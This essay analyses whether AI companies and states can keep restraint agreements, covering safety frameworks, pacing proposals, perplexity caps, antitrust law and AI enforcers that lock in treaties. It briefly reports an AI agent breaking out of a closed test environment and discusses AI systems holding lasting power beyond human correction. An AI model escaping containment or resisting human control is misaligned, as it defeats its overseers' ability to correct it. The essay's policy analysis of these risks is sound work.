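Slow detection undermines cooperation more when the race may end soon. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could survive a 12-month delay in noticing a breach if the discount factor was at least 0.94 per month. If there is also a 5% chance each month that somebody wins the race for good, the required discount factor, not counting that chance, rises to 0.99. If the monthly chance is 6%, cooperation can't survive the delay however patient the parties are.

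Sanctions are a bigger problem. A merchant guild could take its trade away from a port, and the Maghribi traders could refuse to hire an agent who had cheated, but AI companies mostly don't need one another's business. The obvious way to punish a rival for dropping a safeguard is to drop it too, which raises the risk for everybody. A chip supplier such as Nvidia could hurt the offender far more by refusing to sell to it, but would lose a good customer.

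Employees may have more power than rival companies to restrain an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on them in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is a form of multilateral reputation enforced by recruits.

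The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is the word of an interested party, and recruits can reward only the practices they know about. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism too, but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that the company pulls others along in a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety.

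### A threat or an exit?

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks now cover the possibility that a rival doesn't take the same precautions.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made "competitor-contingent commitments", which are meant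 to keep it in line with the industry-wide list when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Its reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also clarified in April that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it to.

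OpenAI's clause is older, dating from the April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*. It says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards "more protective". The *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

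A clause like this could deter a rival in the same way the grim strategy does, so it isn't necessarily a loophole. The threat is credible because a company saves money by relaxing a costly limit.

But OpenAI's clause is a weak threat, because a rival can't tell whether OpenAI would use it, and the more carefully OpenAI followed the clause's conditions, the less the rival would suffer. Those conditions do make the clause a safer way out of a commitment than most.

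Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. Its more ambitious measures bind it only once it is confident in its rivals' restraint, whereas OpenAI's limits apply until a rival abandons restraint. If every company waited for that confidence, none would start, even if they all preferred joint restraint. Confidence may also be hard to reach because, as Anthropic points out, developers can disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

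A rough calculation shows how such exits could spread. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10% chance per year of dropping a safeguard for its own reasons. With no exit clauses, an average of 90% of the companies still have the safeguard at the end of the year. If each company also drops it as soon as any other does, there is a 59% chance that all five keep it and a 41% chance that none do. The clauses would break even only if they deterred companies enough to cut each one's 10% chance to about 2%. If an outsider that ignores the threat has a 50% chance of going ahead without the safeguard, the clauses can't break even, however well they deter the five companies.

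The calculation treats every lost safeguard as equally bad. If the first breach does most of the harm, as Anthropic's argument implies, the later ones matter less. The calculation also assumes that companies would keep an unconditional promise while a rival overtook them. The research organisation GovAI doubts this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

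OpenAI published its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. That order would fit one company's retreat prompting another's, but two companies under the same pressure might also have made similar changes independently. People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they argued over whether its earlier commitments had been unconditional or had always come with escape clauses.

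### From a statement to a delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

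The signatories promised nothing about their own work. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In Cason and Mui's experiments, messages helped mainly when they came from the player who stood to gain by not cooperating. Senior people at the leading companies similarly stand to gain by not cooperating, so their signatures are more informative than those of people at companies far behind.

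On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises its three steps:

1. Companies embed outside evaluators to check that they are working responsibly.
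2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments work with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, to extend this to the whole world.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some of them. If companies let the evaluators report what they find, rivals could learn of a breach much sooner.

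At the end of September the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reports its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company agreed to monitor its own models and to give an internal team the power to make sure the controls worked. These commitments do not make the companies responsible for restraining one another.

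On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

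Outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up by delaying. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would blow the whistle.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they wanted labs to agree on these limits and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that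 broke the rules. They argued that without shared rules the cautious labs would fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI in September, the company had temporarily halted work on its strongest models, and it said the halt had a "real competitive cost".

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose between eight equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's scores even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

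Anthropic responded in kind twelve days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released the company's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. This was a small case of conditional cooperation, in which one company went first at some disadvantage to itself and its rival reciprocated. It worked without an enforcer partly because each company could immediately see what the other had published, and neither had to give up any capability.

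Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was less keen on using perplexity as a limit. It covers only pretraining, and much of a model's skill at science and coding comes from a second stage, reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

Suppose a company alters a model with a perplexity of 8 so that it always gives half of its probability to a meaningless symbol, which the company then filters out. The model now gives every correct prediction half the probability it did before, so its perplexity doubles to 16, but its answers are just as good. An inspector with access to the model would catch such a crude trick, but might miss subtler ones.

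Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the other problem. He estimated from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure it does, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

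Perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, according to a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A cap on computing would miss those gains, while perplexity reflects at least the ones made in pretraining.

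| Step | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | What would breaking it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | It contains no promise to slow down | The signatures are public | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Not for Anthropic | Yes, if evaluators can publish their findings | Bad publicity and unhappy staff |
| September pledge | No | Hardly, where a company's own team does the checking | Some political embarrassment |
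| Six-week delay | No | Only with inside access | A scandal if an employee exposed it |
| 14-day wait | No | Only with inside access | Little, because it is an experiment |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Yes | Partly, if companies report honest scores | Nothing specified |

Only the last of these would make one company's limits part of a bargain with the others, and it is also the least developed.

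### Two or three days

Using a model, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research and development continue during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain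 forecasts, but they suggest that the wait matters more than the delay that made headlines.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks development must slow for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so companies in one country can't provide enough time by themselves. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

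Amodei acknowledged in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up between 30% and 80% of it. The actual loss would be smaller if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, because slowing the leader would then slow them too.

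Companies that publish their models' weights are also hard to restrain. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A single such release, from any country, could meet the condition in OpenAI's clause.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

A pact between companies could also break the law. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

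Punishing those who break a pact may be riskier still. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of American dress manufacturers, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It inspected the shops and ran its own tribunals. This was the sort of private enforcement the Maghribi traders used, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941.

Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of its own precautions, since a company may slow down or let in evaluators whenever it likes. It doesn't settle whether rivals could, without an exemption, agree on a binding cap and penalise anyone who exceeded it. In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits individually. That is probably safer legally, but the other labs could do little if one dropped out.

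Critics suspect the companies of wanting a cartel. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour them over their competitors. Ogilvie made a similar charge against the merchant guilds.

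Anthropic's delay is a modest, partial answer to Sacks. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting compliance with AI legislation protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. Still, big companies can afford mandatory audits and testing more easily than small ones, and Anthropic's policy allows for this by recommending that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A rule can make AI safer and still protect the companies that asked for it, so it makes more sense to judge each rule by whom it restricts. A waiting period for the most capable models would mainly restrict the leading companies.

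The companies' requests for regulation also make sense without any hidden motive. In the five-company example, a company gains 2 by skipping the safety measure, whatever the others do. A fine of more than 2 would therefore make all five comply, and none of them would have to detect or punish a rival's breach. A law can also define a breach for everyone and help managers justify compliance to impatient shareholders. American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

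Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects many contested decisions but supports that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz thinks lawsuits would be enough on their own. A company couldn't pay for the damage from a large enough disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully deter it.

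An outside enforcer would solve much of the companies' problem, but the government needs a reason to act as one. According to ABC News, the White House doesn't want to lose America's edge over China, and Trump signed the September pledge that left each company responsible for its own safety.

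## Could an AI agreement keep enforcing itself for generations?

A government that agrees to police AI today may not want to in thirty years. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, so the officials enforcing it at the end would not be the ones who signed it. Enforcement uses up money and goodwill every year, while leaders and a state's interests change. Edward I, for example, abandoned the crown's promises to England's Jews in return for a tax.

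Enforcers may also get worse at their work. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that a government with no outside rivals is freer to entrench itself and to fight over the spoils. He notes that law codes and large pieces of software tend to decay too, because each change ties more of their parts together until further change becomes very difficult. He also cites a 2023 study finding that premodern states decayed with age. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions would also decay or keep renewing themselves, as competitive industries do.

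Doing without an outside enforcer doesn't solve the problem of making an agreement last for generations. If an enforcer has a 2% chance each year of permanently losing interest, the chance that it is still willing to act is 36% after 50 years and 13% after 100. If there is no enforcer, and each of two states independently has the same 2% chance per year of coming to prefer a race, the chance that both still want the agreement is 13% after 50 years and under 2% after 100. With ten states, the chance falls to 13% after only ten years. States can sometimes adjust the terms to keep a wavering party in, but as computing gets cheaper, more states will be able to break the agreement, and each will need its own reason not to.

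### When one breach ends the game

Repeated punishment works only if the victim is still able to punish. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 5 for cheating a cooperator. Suppose that a breach has a probability *w* of being decisive, in which case the victim can never respond and the cheater gets 5 in every later period. Otherwise both sides defect from then on, as before. Complying is at least as good when

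$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta\,[\,5w + (1-w)\,], \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \frac{0.5}{1-w}.$$

| Chance that a breach is decisive | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | None |

If the chance is above 50%, even a party that valued the distant future as much as today would cheat, because the gamble is worth more than 3 per period on average. Gan's closing response window would have this effect in a long pause, because a breakout that starts later is more likely to succeed.

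Patience can even make conflict more likely. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who share a prize of 100 in every period. Each spends 30 on arms to protect its half, which leaves it with 20. If either attacks, the fighting destroys 30 of that period's prize, and each side has an equal chance of winning. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

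They tested this on 72 students, who each chose between "split" and "flip" in a series of matches. The table gives one side's expected payoff and how often students chose conflict.

| Chance of another period | Peace | Conflict | Students' choices for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

In theory, conflict becomes a better choice than settling once the chance of another period exceeds one third, even if neither side is in decline or misjudges the other. According to *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000), a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

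Governments may be much more cautious than the students, because a student who lost a flip lost a few points, while a state might lose its independence. The rivals in this model also can't agree to disarm, so they have to keep spending heavily on arms even in peace. If each side spent 5 on arms instead of 30, conflict would be worthwhile only when the chance of another period was above three quarters. An AI agreement meant to last therefore needs to take few resources to maintain, as well as be hard to break.

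### Storing the rules in a machine

An AI enforcer might make an agreement last even after the parties lose interest in it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The argument begins with how an institution remembers its purpose. Written rules don't cover every new situation, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an institution's founders could spend a long time teaching an AGI what they meant, going through many difficult cases, and then store it. Later generations could restart it and ask. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the argument, and its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts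 of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The stored AGI's data also has to stay intact. Computers can keep several copies of the same data and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the data from earthquakes and fires.

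An AI's goals can change as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, it could run many copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them debate. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' goals, a very cautious institution could keep them from hearing it, or even halt philosophy or technological progress.

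Finally, the institution must defeat its challengers. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AIs could then do all its essential work, watch for anyone building rival weapons and outnumber the human population. These AIs would not stall, as the officers in Dragu and Polborn's model could do to bring down a ruler. Natural disasters would rarely threaten such an institution, because its machines could run on nuclear power even if dust blocked out the sun for years.

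Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and about keeping power are solid, but they are less sure that anyone can align an AGI in the first place or rule out every source of drift. They argue that such institutions are feasible but say little about how likely people are to build one. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century in history.

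Hanson attacked the idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He also wrote that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. Resetting an AI to its original state answers the point about values fairly well. It answers the point about decay less well, because software often stops working well when the world around it changes. An AI that never changed would have the same problem unless it also stopped the world from changing.

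### Who would build the enforcer?

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could use such an AI to solve their commitment problems. They could design it together to pursue a compromise between their interests, then give it the military power to enforce the compromise.

This AI would be an external enforcer, however long it lasted. The states would still have to agree to build it, arm it and leave it alone, and nobody above them could make them do so. That agreement would have to enforce itself, though only until the AI was strong enough to resist both sides.

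Suppose a working enforcer is worth 50 to each of two states. A state that secretly builds in its own control over the enforcer gets 100 if the other doesn't notice. If the other notices, they race, which is worth 20 to each. Honesty is the better choice only if the chance of going unnoticed is below 37.5%. Each state has to resist temptation for perhaps a few years rather than centuries, but it could win everything with one successful breach.

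The Genoese kept their podestà in check by making him weak and temporary. An AI that has to restrain two great powers for centuries can't be weak or temporary, so its builders would have to get its loyalties right at the start.

MacAskill describes a version that doesn't need a single enforcer. Each country would keep its own forces, but all of their military and police AIs would follow the treaty and refuse orders to break it. This is closer to self-enforcement, since neither country hands power to a third party. Each country would have to verify the other's AIs, which MacAskill thinks may become possible if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Each would also have to be sure that the other had no secret army of AIs without these limits.

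Some recent work starts with less ambitious tools. Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* explores AI agents that would follow treaties, as a way for states to make commitments and assure one another that they are complying. States and companies can act only through agents, as *Law-Following AI 3* points out, so if a state can't show that its AI agents will carry out an agreement, its rivals will be reluctant to sign. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that countries would have to solve several open technical problems before they could prove to each other how their AIs behave.

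AI agents could also make conditional promises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) imagines agents that run AI companies and commit not to exceed certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. It expects software such as smart contracts, which carry out their terms automatically, to be the most useful tool in the short term. A smart contract could confiscate the deposit of a company that broke its promise, but someone would still have to detect the breach and report it truthfully. The same tools can also enforce threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of automated blackmail and considers limiting how firmly AI agents can commit themselves.

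The AI Futures Project takes the idea furthest in the scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*. In it, a superintelligence named Consensus-1 enforces a treaty that divides the resources of space between rival AIs and humans. A reader objected on the project's blog that it was an illusion to think humans would remain in charge of the system.

### Leaving room to correct mistakes

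An arrangement that nobody can leave would also preserve its founders' mistakes. Suppose they ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, and better algorithms then double what developers can do with each operation every year. After ten years, the largest legal run would achieve about 1,000 times as much as the founders intended to allow. They might also have set the limit too low and held back useful medical research for a century.

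Hanson thinks that any central power strong enough to limit competition could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. He had long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilization or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he wrote that he had missed a worse possibility, a competent world government with bad values. Even a temporary arrangement could become permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

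Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resist every change except those made through approved channels, such as a democratic vote. For a treaty between two states, the obvious channel is joint consent. But either state could then block a change that both had good reason to make, in the hope of getting something in exchange. Fearon describes renegotiation as a bargaining problem in which a state threatens to stop cooperating unless it gets better terms. If amendments are easy to demand, states may make this threat often, and each will have less reason to rely on the current rules.

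Making the terms permanent could also delay agreement. In Fearon's model, states bargain harder when they will have to live with the result for longer, so an agreement meant to last for centuries might take decades to negotiate. A ten-year deal puts much less at stake. For a state that discounts the future at 1% a year, the first ten years account for less than a tenth of the value of permanent terms.

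A deal that expires gives each side a reason to cheat near the end. If both know it will end for good on a fixed date, cooperation can unravel backwards from that date. If they may renew it, cooperation depends on how likely they think renewal is. The table shows how likely renewal must be for a party to comply in the last year of each term. It uses the same prisoner's dilemma, with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, and assumes that both sides defect for good if renewal fails.

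| Length of each term | If no breach can be decisive | If a breach has a 25% chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 94% |
| 5 years | 23% | 79% |
| 10 years | 16% | 71% |
| 25 years | 12% | 63% |

An expiry date does little to weaken an agreement's credibility when no breach can be decisive, since even a modest chance of renewal gives both sides a reason to comply. But if a single breach could give one side a permanent win, the parties must be fairly sure of renewal, and much surer if the terms are short. This is a problem for AI agreements, because rapid progress is a good reason to choose short terms.

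A review date is safer than an expiry date in this respect, because the agreement continues if the talks fail. However, the side that benefits from the old terms can then let the talks fail. If the rules on the chips Aarne and Petrie describe expired unless renewed, an outdated rule could not survive by neglect, but a single state could let everyone's chips lock by refusing to renew the rules.
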